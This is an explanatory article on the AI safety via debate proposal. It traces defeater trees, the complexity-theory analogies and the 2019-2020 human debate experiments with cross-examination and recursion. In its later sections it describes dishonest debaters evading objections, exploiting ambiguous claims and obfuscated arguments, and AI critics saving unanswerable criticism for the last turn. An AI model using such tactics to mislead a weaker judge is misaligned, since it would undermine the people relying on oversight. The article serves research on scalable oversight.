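# AI debates in which each side must rebut the other's arguments: defeater trees and their weaknesses

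## AI debate, defeaters and the structure of a defeater tree

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a judge decides which of them won. The judge is a person or a weaker AI model who cannot check the whole argument alone, and so depends on each debater to expose the other's errors. In some versions, each debater must say what is wrong with the opponent's argument. The opponent may then say what is wrong with that objection, and the exchange can continue for many rounds. All the possible objections at every point form a tree. Philosophers and computer scientists studied such trees in the theory of defeasible reasoning long before anyone proposed training AI systems with them. The term "defeater", meaning an objection that gives reason to reject an argument, comes from that field.

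### The oversight problem and the debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image or picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and the system learns by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform, but a person can still recognise success. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip joint by joint, for example, but anyone can see whether it did one. With still harder tasks, a person looking at the result cannot tell good from bad, because the behaviour is too complex or the flaw too subtle. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the examples of an agent working in computer security and an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots.

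A second system could point out flaws in the first system's answer. But the judge may be unable to evaluate the criticism either, since it can also be flawed, and so can any criticism of it. Debate extends this chain of criticism, with the two systems trading objections until the judge knows enough to decide.

In AI debate, both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner, perhaps after being told to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. In training, a system plays against a copy of itself many times, as the Go program AlphaZero did. After training, users can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

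Debate rests on the conjecture that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this is true, both debaters will try to tell the truth at every equilibrium of the game. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. They treated the conjecture as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

The running example is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. A judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge's feeling of certainty is not a reason to stop, because the judge may have felt certain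 of Bali before hearing about the passport, and certain of Alaska before hearing about the faster service. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska.

A full answer to the question would also cover beaches, seasons and much else, but the debaters skip nearly all of this and follow one line of argument. OpenAI hoped the dispute would narrow to simpler and simpler factual claims until the judge could decide one directly. The full reason for an answer is still the whole tree of points and counterpoints, but a single path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between Go professionals is evidence about which opening move was better.

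This narrowing works only if one flaw is enough to lose the debate. Competitive human debaters lose credit for every opposing argument they leave unanswered, but in AI debate, a debater who shows that one of the opponent's points is wrong should win, whatever other points remain. Irving and colleagues thought judges might still believe an emotionally convincing point after a weaker point made alongside it had been refuted. They also saw a problem when a conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence, because refuting one piece proves little. They proposed requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if the debater overstated it.

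Another example, a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, shows why it matters that an objector commits to a location. Alice says that the proof is wrong and that a particular lemma is the first mistake. Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree only about a single inference that a judge can check, even if it contains technical terms the judge does not know. Alice cannot keep moving her objection to later lemmas, because she claimed at the start that this lemma was the first mistake.

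### The comparison with NP and PSPACE

The paper supports the conjecture with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class P contains the problems that such a procedure can solve. NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that such a procedure can check. Finding a school timetable without clashes may take a very long search, but checking a finished timetable is quick. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

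Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure $H$ and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. A judge working alone can answer questions in P. If one system offers an answer with supporting evidence and the judge checks it, the pair can handle NP. Adding an opponent changes the condition for winning: the proponent must now find a statement that holds up against every possible reply. Each further exchange adds another layer of the same kind:

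$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, the proponent can choose an opening statement, and then an answer to each reply, so that the judge sides with the proponent on question $q$ whatever the opponent says. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

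Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a question too large to check directly. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says there are seven. Bob asks for the count in each half. The true counts are four below 8 and two from 8 to 15, so Alice must lie about at least one half to reach seven. She says the upper half has three. Bob challenges that count, and Alice must divide the half again. She must then give a false count for one of the quarters, then for a pair of numbers, and finally for a single number, by claiming that, say, 15 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and then divide 15 by 3. If Alice had given the true total, she could have answered truthfully at every step, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge. Four halvings are enough for 16 numbers, and a hundred are enough for all the numbers below $2^{100}$,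 which no one could check one by one.

The paper presents these results only as analogies, and nobody expected a trainable system to solve every problem in PSPACE. The results suggest that, in principle, the quality of the debaters would set the limit, rather than the weakness of the judge. The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes within its small range, an assumption that Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) singles out. Human judges don't meet this standard. Irving and colleagues cited belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, and doubted that every sound judgement breaks down as neatly as a sum does.

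In the paper's one completed experiment, two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. With six randomly chosen pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater chose the pixels, after each had committed to a digit, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. Without that commitment it won only 74.4%, so holding the dishonest debater to a stated claim made lying considerably harder. The result supports the idea that true evidence is easier to find than misleading evidence. It has little bearing on chains of objection and reply, because the debaters could not misreport a pixel or object to an earlier argument.

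### Defeaters and what they attack

The older literature is more useful for such chains. Reasoning is defeasible when it justifies a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so that new information can make a reasoner give up the conclusion while keeping every premise. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, traces the philosophical use of the term to H. L. A. Hart's 1948 work on law. Someone who has seen many swans, all white, has good reason to think that all swans are white. A black swan in Australia overturns that conclusion, but the premise that the earlier swans were white is still true.

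Information that has this effect is a defeater. In a debate, where a judge takes the place of the solitary reasoner, a defeater is a statement that, if it stands, gives the judge reason to reject an earlier claim or argument. Pollock distinguished two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false, as the black swan is. An *undercutting* defeater attacks the link between the reasons and the conclusion, and leaves open whether the conclusion is true. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) gives the example of an object that looks red, which is ordinarily a reason to believe it is red. An observer who learns that a red lamp is shining on the object loses that reason, but gains no reason to think the object is some other colour.

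An objector can also deny a premise. Modgil and Prakken's tutorial *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* gives the example of someone who reasons that John was in London this morning because he was in Holland Park, which is in London. The inference is valid, but Jan then reports meeting John in Amsterdam at about the same time, which is a reason to doubt that John was in Holland Park.

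Pollock held that rebutting and undercutting are enough to describe all defeat, and the Holland Park story suggests how premise attacks might fit in. Suppose the speaker supports the premise by adding "I saw John there while jogging." Jan's same report now counts against an intermediate conclusion rather than a premise, which makes it a rebutting defeater. The classification therefore depends on how much of the argument the speaker has written out. This matters in debate because each debater decides how much to spell out.

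The meaning of "rebut" varies between sources. In debate rules, to rebut an argument is to say what is wrong with it by naming the faulty subclaim or inference. "Step-specific objection" is a clearer name for that. Pollock's rebutting defeater need not name a fault. The black swan, for example, shows that the generalisation is false without identifying any error in the reasoning that led to it. An independent counter-argument is a separate argument for the opposite conclusion that names no fault in the opponent's argument. García and Simari's *Defeasible Logic Programming* (2004) uses "rebut" for any counter-argument. The terms correspond as follows.

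| What the objection attacks | Example | Name in debate terms |
|---|---|---|
| The final conclusion | A black swan, against "all swans are white" | Independent counter-argument |
| An intermediate conclusion | Jan's report, once the speaker has given a reason for placing John in the park | Step-specific objection |
| An inference | The red lamp, against "it looks red, so it is red" | Step-specific objection |
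| A premise | Jan's report, when the speaker merely assumed that John was in the park | Step-specific objection |

The holiday debate mixes these types. Bob's "Bali" is an independent counter-argument because it doesn't attack any argument for Alaska. Alice's passport objection attacks an unstated premise of the case for Bali, namely that the traveller can get there in time. Bob's last reply attacks a premise of that objection.

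García and Simari decide whether an attack succeeds by comparing the counter-argument with the part of the argument it attacks. If the counter-argument is better, it is a *proper* defeater; if neither is better, it is a *blocking* defeater; if it is worse, it is not a defeater. By default, they treat the more specific argument as better. For example, suppose Tina is a chicken, and therefore a bird. Birds usually fly but chickens usually do not, and the rule about chickens takes precedence because it is more specific. If Tina is also scared, a rule that scared chickens fly is more specific still, so the conclusion changes to Tina flying. AI debate has no such formula, so the comparison depends on the judge's opinion of the two statements.

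### Marking a tree by hand

Since a defeater is itself an argument, it can have defeaters too. García and Simari arrange these arguments in what they call a dialectical tree, which debate research can call a defeater tree. The root is an argument, and the children of each node are all of its defeaters. *A Framework for Combining Defeasible Argumentation with Labeled Deduction* compares each branch to an exchange between a proponent and an opponent. A node stands if and only if all its defeaters fall, so a leaf, which has no defeaters, always stands.

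The following tree has the shape of one of García and Simari's abstract examples, filled in with everyday matter.

- **A.** The picnic should go ahead on Saturday, because the forecast is dry.
  - **B**, against A. That forecast is for a different town.
    - **D**, against B. The two towns share one forecast.
  - **C**, against A. The park is closed on Saturday.
    - **E**, against C. The closure notice is last year's.
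    - **F**, against C. The closure applies only to the car park.

The marking starts at the bottom, where D, E and F stand because they are leaves. B falls because D stands. C falls because E stands, though F alone would also have defeated it. Both defeaters of A have fallen, so A stands and the picnic goes ahead.

One debater now adds a seventh argument, G, against D: a ridge separates the towns, and the weather service issues a forecast for each. G is a leaf, so it stands and D falls. B then stands because D was its only defeater, and A falls. C still fails, but that no longer saves A, because one standing defeater is enough to defeat it. An objection to E instead would not have changed the status of C or A, since F also defeats C.

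Defeating the root argument does not establish the opposite conclusion. In a seven-node example from García and Simari, an argument for a claim *a* has three defeaters, one of which has no defeater itself. That one is enough to defeat the argument, so a program can skip the other branches, as a chess program skips lines that cannot affect its choice of move. But nothing in the example supports "not *a*", so their system returns "undecided". Likewise, a debater who refutes the opponent's case has not shown that its conclusion is false.

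Defeater trees correspond exactly to the debate game. A node stands when, for every objection to it, there is a reply that stands, which is the same alternation of "for every" and "there is" as in the PSPACE formula. Suppose A stands and a proponent defends it against an opponent who may pick any objection. Every objection the opponent can pick is a fallen node, so it has at least one standing defeater, which the proponent plays. The opponent again faces a standing node, and this repeats until the proponent plays a leaf. If A falls, the opponent can play a standing defeater and then follow the same strategy. So the debater who is right about the root can always make the last move, and the judge has to see only one branch. This assumes that the debaters know which nodes stand and that the judge accepts only genuine defeaters. It also requires bad arguments to have defeaters, an assumption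 that Demski later made explicit.

### Reinstatement and the length of a line

An argument is reinstated when its attackers are themselves defeated, as happened to A in the picnic tree. Pollock illustrates this by continuing the swan story. An ornithologist named Herbert says that not all swans are white, which defeats the generalisation from observed swans. Then Simon, a reliable informant, says that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts the inference from Herbert's word without giving any evidence about swans, and the original generalisation is once again reasonable to believe. The scared chicken example works in the same way, with a more specific rule defeating the rule that had defeated "birds fly". In a tree without branches, the root stands if the number of defeaters below it is even and falls if the number is odd.

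The marking rule needs leaves, and a line of objections might never reach one. García and Simari therefore admit only lines that meet four conditions:

1. The line is finite.
2. The arguments on each side are consistent with one another, so no one can defend a claim by asserting something that contradicts it.
3. No one may bring back an argument, or a part of an argument, that has already appeared in the line.
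4. Only a proper defeater can answer a blocking defeater.

The last condition stops a side from winning merely by adding more reasons of equal weight. For example, Hobbes is a tiger, so he is presumably dangerous, but he is also a baby, so he is presumably harmless. Neither reason outweighs the other. Someone then adds that Hobbes is a pet, which is an equally strong reason to think he is harmless. Without the condition, "pet" would defeat "tiger" and reinstate "baby", so two equal reasons would beat one merely because they were given in sequence.

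The choice of these conditions affects results. García and Simari give an example of a line in which the root survives if the rules forbid only repeating an argument, but is defeated if they also forbid the inconsistent move that made the repetition possible. The results of AI debates depend on the protocol's rules in the same way. Ending a debate is also harder than ending a line in the logical system. A finite program contains finitely many arguments, so a ban on repetition eventually exhausts them, but a debater writing in ordinary language can always produce a new sentence. Irving and colleagues capped the number of statements and proposed asking judges for their opinion at several stages. If each new statement still swings that opinion near the end, the debate is not working.

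### Two arguments that attack each other

The smallest case without a natural leaf has two arguments. Pollock describes a person in a windowless room who hears from Jones that it is raining and from Smith that it is not, and who trusts them equally. Each report is a reason to reject the other, so marking either one requires first marking the other. García and Simari's ban on repetition removes this circularity. In a tree rooted at either report, the other report is an undefeated leaf, so both roots are defeated and the answer is again "undecided".

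*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) gives a way to reach the same verdict without building a tree. The method uses only a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which, regardless of what the arguments say. An argument is *acceptable* with respect to a set $S$ if some member of $S$ attacks each of its attackers. Let $F(S)$ be the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to $S$. The *grounded extension* is the smallest set that $F$ leaves unchanged. With finitely many arguments, one finds it by starting from the empty set and applying $F$ until nothing new appears. For the six-node picnic tree, the first application yields D, E and F, which have no attackers. The second adds A, which D and E defend, and the third adds nothing. For Jones and Smith, the first application yields the empty set, because each report has an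 attacker and the empty set has no member to attack that attacker. The process stops there, so a cautious reasoner accepts neither report.

Dung also defined a bolder standard, the *preferred extension*: a largest possible set of arguments that do not attack one another and that defends every member. Two arguments that attack each other have two preferred extensions, each containing one of the arguments. Pollock rejected picking one of these extensions. A person choosing between two equally good picnic sites can reasonably pick at random, but a doctor with equally good evidence for two diseases should not choose a diagnosis that way, since the wrong treatment could do more harm than none. A reasoner should leave the tie unresolved in its beliefs and can then take it into account when deciding what to do.

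Theorists disagree about whether a deadlocked argument can still defeat other arguments. In an example that García and Simari discuss, Nixon lives in Chicago. Chicago residents presumably own guns, but those who are pacifists presumably do not. Nixon is a Quaker, which suggests that he is a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he is not. García and Simari's system leaves his pacifism undecided but still concludes that he owns a gun, because the Republican argument blocks the only objection to that conclusion. For Pollock, a deadlocked argument can still provisionally defeat others, and on that view nobody should accept that Nixon owns a gun. Under Dung's grounded semantics, no argument in the example is acceptable, because every argument has an attacker.

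A deadlock breaks when one side makes an attack that the other cannot counter. Dung gives the example of two people whose countries are at war, arguing over who is blocking negotiations. One says that the other's government refuses to recognise his own. The other replies that the refusal is mutual, and at this point neither has the advantage. The first then says that the other's government is a terrorist one. If true, this would justify his own side's refusal, so it undercuts the inference from "refused recognition" to "responsible for the blockage". Nothing in the example attacks this claim, so it enters the grounded extension at the first step, and the opening argument, which it defends, enters at the second.

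This asymmetry is a reason to make debaters name the faulty step. A dishonest debater can answer an independent counter-argument with another one, leaving the judge with two opposed cases that seem similarly convincing. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who successfully argued that a question was too hard to settle, but when both debaters give confident and opposite answers, the judge still has to choose. A sound objection to a particular inference or premise is harder to match, provided the opponent's argument has a specific fault that the honest debater can find. The 2018 game did not require such objections. A statement could be any sentence of moderate length, including a new argument that did not address the opponent's reasoning.

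## From free argument to compulsory recursion, 2018 to 2020

For the first informal trials of the 2018 game with people, Irving and colleagues built a website where two players argued about whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the photograph, but each player could reveal one pixel. Suppose the animal is a cat, and Alice says that a small rectangle contains its green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Lying was extremely difficult when the players knew the game. Arguments about physics, however, rarely involve anything the judge can check as easily as a pixel.

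### The physics debates of 2019

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate on questions of that harder kind. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) starts with a layperson who hires a physicist. If the layperson pays according to how good each answer looks, the physicist has a reason to give lazy or wrong answers. Training an AI system on human ratings creates the same incentive. The team therefore looked for rules that would make human experts give honest answers to people who could not check the answers themselves. If no such rules exist for people, supervising AI systems with superhuman expertise will probably be difficult too.

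Two people who understood the question stood in for the AI systems. The honest debater defended the correct answer and told the truth throughout, while the dishonest debater defended a clearly worse answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. One was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

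The team wanted questions that careful judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. Each question also needed one clear answer, but no simple, conclusive argument for it. A question about slinkies caused difficulty because videos show what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation. The team was already fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics, and wanted to test less exact reasoning.

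At first the team planned a statistical study. Debaters would alternate statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, would judge the transcripts. The team would compare the judges' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed, and the team then brought in better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still failed, even when very capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

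This led the team to set a stricter test, in which judges had to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted rules that gave honesty a systematic advantage, so a small improvement over a baseline would not have been enough. The new target was also quicker to check, so they could change the rules and try again sooner.

They published this target without a measured accuracy. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes the project's later stages and gives no accuracy figure either. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Barnes called "experiments" a slightly strong word for this work. People played the game strategically, and the team changed the rules when dishonesty worked. This method is good at finding faults, since a few debates can show that a dishonest tactic works.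 The evidence that the rule changes fixed those faults is weaker, because it consists of examples, theoretical arguments and the team's judgement.

### What went wrong in free text

In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often steer the discussion away from the flaw in the argument. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. In many debates, both debaters ended up repeating the most persuasive parts of their cases.

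The dishonest debater could also control how the problem was framed. A typical dishonest argument divided the question in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer under that division. Debates went worse when the honest debater could only attack such an argument than when the honest debater built the case. The team also worried that speaking first or last would give a debater an advantage. They wanted a symmetrical format in which both debaters moved at the same time, and each built an argument and attacked the other's.

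Barnes explained to Filan that more careful reading by the judge would not have solved the problem. A listener who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake cannot tell which alleged mistake to examine. The rules should therefore use the debaters' knowledge of where to look to choose the topic.

### The rules for each round

The resulting rules divide a debate into rounds, and each round after the opening one concerns a single disputed point from the round before.

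1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it.
2. Both write an argument for their position at the same time. Each argument has two to four claims and at most 250 characters, including the position itself.
3. Both then write objections to the opponent's argument, again at the same time. An objection can concern a particular claim or the overall structure of the argument. A debater may make any number of objections within a further 250 characters.
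4. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's own argument. A debater who challenges an objection accepts that the whole debate may depend on it.
5. If there are any challenged objections, one of them becomes the subject of a new round, with one debater defending the original claim and the other defending the objection. Whoever wins the new round wins the debate.
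6. Each new round uses up one level of a fixed depth limit. When no levels remain, or when no challenged objections remain, the judge decides the current round.

Both kinds of objection target a specific step in the argument. Because a debater can attack the argument's structure, the rules cover misleading arguments made of true claims, at least in principle.

The judge may read earlier rounds for context but should decide only the last one, asking whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection added than without it. The judge is also told that both debaters are trying to win, and that exactly one is trying to be as helpful as possible and make true claims. The judge can therefore accept as true any statement both debaters agree on, and should rule against a debater who has clearly lied. Looking for a lie can be much easier than weighing two long arguments about unfamiliar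 physics.

Two AI debaters might both lie, which would make this instruction false. Barnes and colleagues argued that honesty would still be the best strategy if judges prefer it to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. They were less sure about training, because if judges reliably reward only complete honesty, a system that lies often may get no signal that lying less is an improvement.

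### Counting primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules by asking how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight, but the dishonest debater claims nine. As in the halving game of 2018, the debaters support their totals with counts for smaller ranges. The dishonest debater claims five primes up to 10, and the honest debater objects because there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The dishonest debater challenges the objection, and the next round concerns only that count.

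To reach a total of five primes, the dishonest debater needs three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The error is hard to see because "between" could include or exclude 5. If the range includes 5, it contains two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, it contains only 7.

Before objecting, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of "<", ">" and "=". The judge does not see this exchange unless a debater later quotes it. The dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater therefore objects that the range contains only one prime. The dishonest debater challenges this too, so the next round is about whether the range contains one prime or two. Neither debater objects further, and the judge decides with the definition in view.

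If the dishonest debater had included 5, the honest debater would have objected to the structure of the argument, because the two counts would no longer add up to the number of primes up to 10. The dishonest debater could choose which error to commit to when answering the question, but had to commit to one of them.

### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Ambiguity became a serious problem once the team introduced recursion. A dishonest debater claims $X$ and that $X$ implies $Y$, but $X$ has two readings: $X_1$, which is true but does not imply $Y$, and $X_2$, which implies $Y$ but is false. The dishonest debater defends $X_1$ when the honest one attacks $X$, and relies on $X_2$ when the honest one attacks the inference. The judge sees only part of the argument in each round, so the change of meaning is easy to miss.

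This happened in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its volume below the waterline does increase, but that does not make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in that volume would make the water spill, but the volume does not increase. The honest debater could try to explain both readings to the judge, but this did not work reliably in 250 characters. Judges also could not simply punish ambiguous statements, because honest debaters cannot avoid making them at that length.

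Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but this was impossible because an opponent could take the debate in too many directions. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that lacks the later knowledge.

In cross-examination, a debater picks any of the opponent's earlier claims, objections or answers and writes a question about it of up to 200 characters. A copy of the opponent, saved just after it wrote the chosen statement, answers in up to 200 characters. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the debate moved to next, so it cannot interpret the statement to suit that part. The questioner may ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge the most useful answer.

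In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the saved copy whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the usual answer is "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water. If the usual answer is "ice and air", it attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes rather than sinking. If the answers vary, the honest debater can quote the contradiction.

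The copy could also avoid committing to an answer. Barnes and colleagues hoped that a judge who saw the evasion would not let the debater rely on the same claim later. They found cross-examination promising in several practical cases, but thought a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

Human debaters can't be copied, so the team proposed two substitutes. In one, a debater surprised by an answer can return the debate to the point where the statement in question first appeared and replay it with the answer fixed. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back. In the other, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. When a debater asks a question, the opponent answers it, and so does the opponent's partner, who has seen only the earlier part of the debate. The questioner's partner then tries to identify which answer came from the opponent's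 partner, and a correct guess wins the debate for the questioner.

The team had not tested the version with partners, and a commenter on their report pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so a dishonest team should demand the test whenever its chance of persuading the judge falls below 50%. The rules Barnes and Christiano described in December 2020 remove the guessing. The absent teammate answers the question, which gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

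AI debaters would avoid these practical difficulties, but cross-examination might make their training unstable. A dishonest debater does best if all its copies give the same answer and the honest debater, which is another copy of the same system, cannot predict that answer. Barnes and colleagues compare this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. All four players are identical, teammates lose if they play different moves, and no team can communicate in secret. Any reasoning that lets a player predict its teammate's move also lets the opponents predict it. The researchers thought this game has no equilibrium. If so, the 2018 hope that debaters tell the truth at every equilibrium cannot be used to predict how they would behave.

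### The claimed rise from PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends the 2018 result from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose yes answers all have proofs, possibly exponentially long, that can be checked in exponential time. They explain this using a computation with $2^n$ steps whose memory always holds more than the judge can read.

Suppose the dishonest debater states a false final result. If the debaters could write out the computation's memory at the halfway point, the honest debater could say which half contained an error and repeat the process, as in the prime-counting game. But the dishonest debater can give only a loose description of the halfway point. Each half may fit exponentially many readings of that description, even if no reading fits both halves. No practical number of questions will then show which half is wrong.

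With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, saved at the start, about any single bit of the memory at any step. Suppose the copy has a usual answer for each bit, which it gives more than half the time. Together, these answers describe a complete computation, as if the dishonest debater had written it out in advance. An honest debater who can predict them always knows which half of the computation contains the error, and repeated halving eventually leaves only one step. The judge can check the few bits that this step uses. If the dishonest debater changes one of them, the honest debater asks the saved copy about that bit several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

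The argument requires debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find errors in exponentially long computations. It also requires the honest debater to know how its opponent would answer. Barnes told Filan that the debaters would be copies of one model and would share activations, the internal values a neural network computes as it runs. Without that sharing, each copy might put its effort into its own side and fail to predict the other copy's answers.

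*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later defined cross-examination formally. Under its definition, the debaters and the judge can question independent copies of the debaters that cannot communicate, and the judge need not read the whole transcript. One debater writes out an entire computation, the other gives the location of an alleged mistake, and the judge checks only that location. For a computation of $T$ steps, the judge's time grows with $\log T$. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses "cross-examination" for the exchange in which one side computes and the other accepts or points to an error. The 2019 rule had the narrower purpose of holding a debater to what it meant when it spoke.

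### The meta-question and probabilities

By December 2020, debaters argued about which of two answers to a question was better, rather than whether a claim was true. Some claims are hard to call either true or false. Barnes and Christiano give the example "The King of France is bald", when France has no king. To support an answer, a debater listed subquestions and answered them, and the opponent could propose different answers.

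This format needed its own protection against misleading arguments made of true parts. If all the opponent's subanswers were correct, an honest debater who had to attack one of them would have no useful choice. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a meta-question to every argument: given the answers in this round, which answer to the main question is better? The honest debater can accept all the opponent's subanswers and continue the debate on the meta-question, arguing that they don't support the conclusion. The 2019 rules already allowed objections to an argument's structure, and the meta-question made room for them in every round.

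Probabilities required another change. Suppose an honest debater correctly gives a statement a 98% chance of being true, and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%. Such statements turn out true 98 times in 100, and each time the dishonest estimate looks slightly better. If whichever estimate looks better wins the debate, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by how strongly the outcome favoured one stated probability over the other. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains $\ln(0.9999/0.98) \approx 0.02$ when the statement is true and loses $\ln(0.02/0.0001) \approx 5.3$ when it is false. Over 100 such statements, it gains about 2 points and loses about 10.6, for a net loss of about 8.6.

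### Paying to choose the branch

The 2019 rules did not specify how to choose among several challenged objections. One simple method is to pick a debater at random and let that debater choose. But a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever it was picked, and the debate might never reach a point the judge could understand. This would make the procedure useless even if the dishonest debater never won, because most debates would end in draws.

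Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by attaching a small score penalty to the choice. After each round, both debaters say whether they will accept the penalty to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater takes the penalty and chooses the next branch. If both will, one of them, picked at random, chooses.

Suppose a win is worth 100 points and each choice deducts 2. An honest debater who knows of an error five levels down can lose 10 points reaching it and then win 100. A dishonest debater who explores a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds an error to win them back. The deduction therefore leaves the choice to a debater who expects to gain from further scrutiny. This works only if the honest debater knows which branch to choose, and in a sufficiently long or confusing argument, neither debater may be able to tell.

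The post *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) discusses AI critics that learned to save their best criticism for the final turn, when nobody could answer it. A researcher replying to the post suggested recursion payments as one remedy, because they would let the other debater buy another round and respond.

In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* asked for outsiders who were good at physics and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges had five minutes for the final round. Judges in the later tests had to answer all five questions correctly on a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which selected careful readers who were not physicists. Barnes and Christiano published no win rates from these debates. They thought they had dealt with evasion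 and ambiguity, but reported that they had no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the faulty step.

### Objections that nobody has to make

In the 2019 rules, recursion is compulsory once a debater has challenged an objection, as long as the depth limit allows another round. But objecting is optional, so a debater can ignore everything the opponent says and go to the judge with an independent counter-argument, made up of two to four claims for its own answer. If the opponent also makes no objections, the judge gets two opposed arguments with no disputed step.

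Under the instructions, if the debate ends before the depth limit, the judge should assume that each conceded objection would probably have succeeded and that no other claim has an obvious fault. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this is wrong, because debaters object and concede for tactical reasons. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that gives them a better than 10% chance, however weak it is. The honest debater should challenge it only if they are more likely to win that way than by conceding. A concession may therefore depend more on the debaters' odds of winning than on whether the objection is sound.

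The choice of branch can also protect a faulty argument from scrutiny. In their tests, Barnes and colleagues let the malicious debater choose which challenged objection to pursue. They meant this as a conservative assumption, since rules that work under it should also work when the choice is fairer. But suppose the honest debater objects to the false claim in the opponent's argument, the dishonest debater objects to a true claim in the honest debater's argument, and each challenges the other's objection. The dishonest debater can then pick the objection to the true claim. The honest debater can still win by defending that claim, but the judge never has to decide about the false one.

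Giving the debaters different roles can prevent one of them from winning by staying silent. In the protocol that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses, one debater reports a probability for each successive bit of a computation. The other, called the cross-examiner, can only accept each report or stop the debate and dispute it, and loses if it never objects. Under the 2019 rules, both debaters present a case of their own, so either can win without finding fault with the other's. Demski criticised this gap later in 2020.

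## A debate made only of defeaters, 2020

On 29 December 2020, Demski posted *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, which defends debate without requiring the debaters to divide a claim into parts. Earlier defences relied on factored cognition, the idea that people can answer a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, as the debaters do when they count primes by halves. Demski was unsure of those defences and wanted a reason to expect honesty that would hold even if they failed. In Demski's game, one debater opens with a proposal, and after that a debater scores only by defeating the previous statement.

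### Bad outcomes that someone can explain

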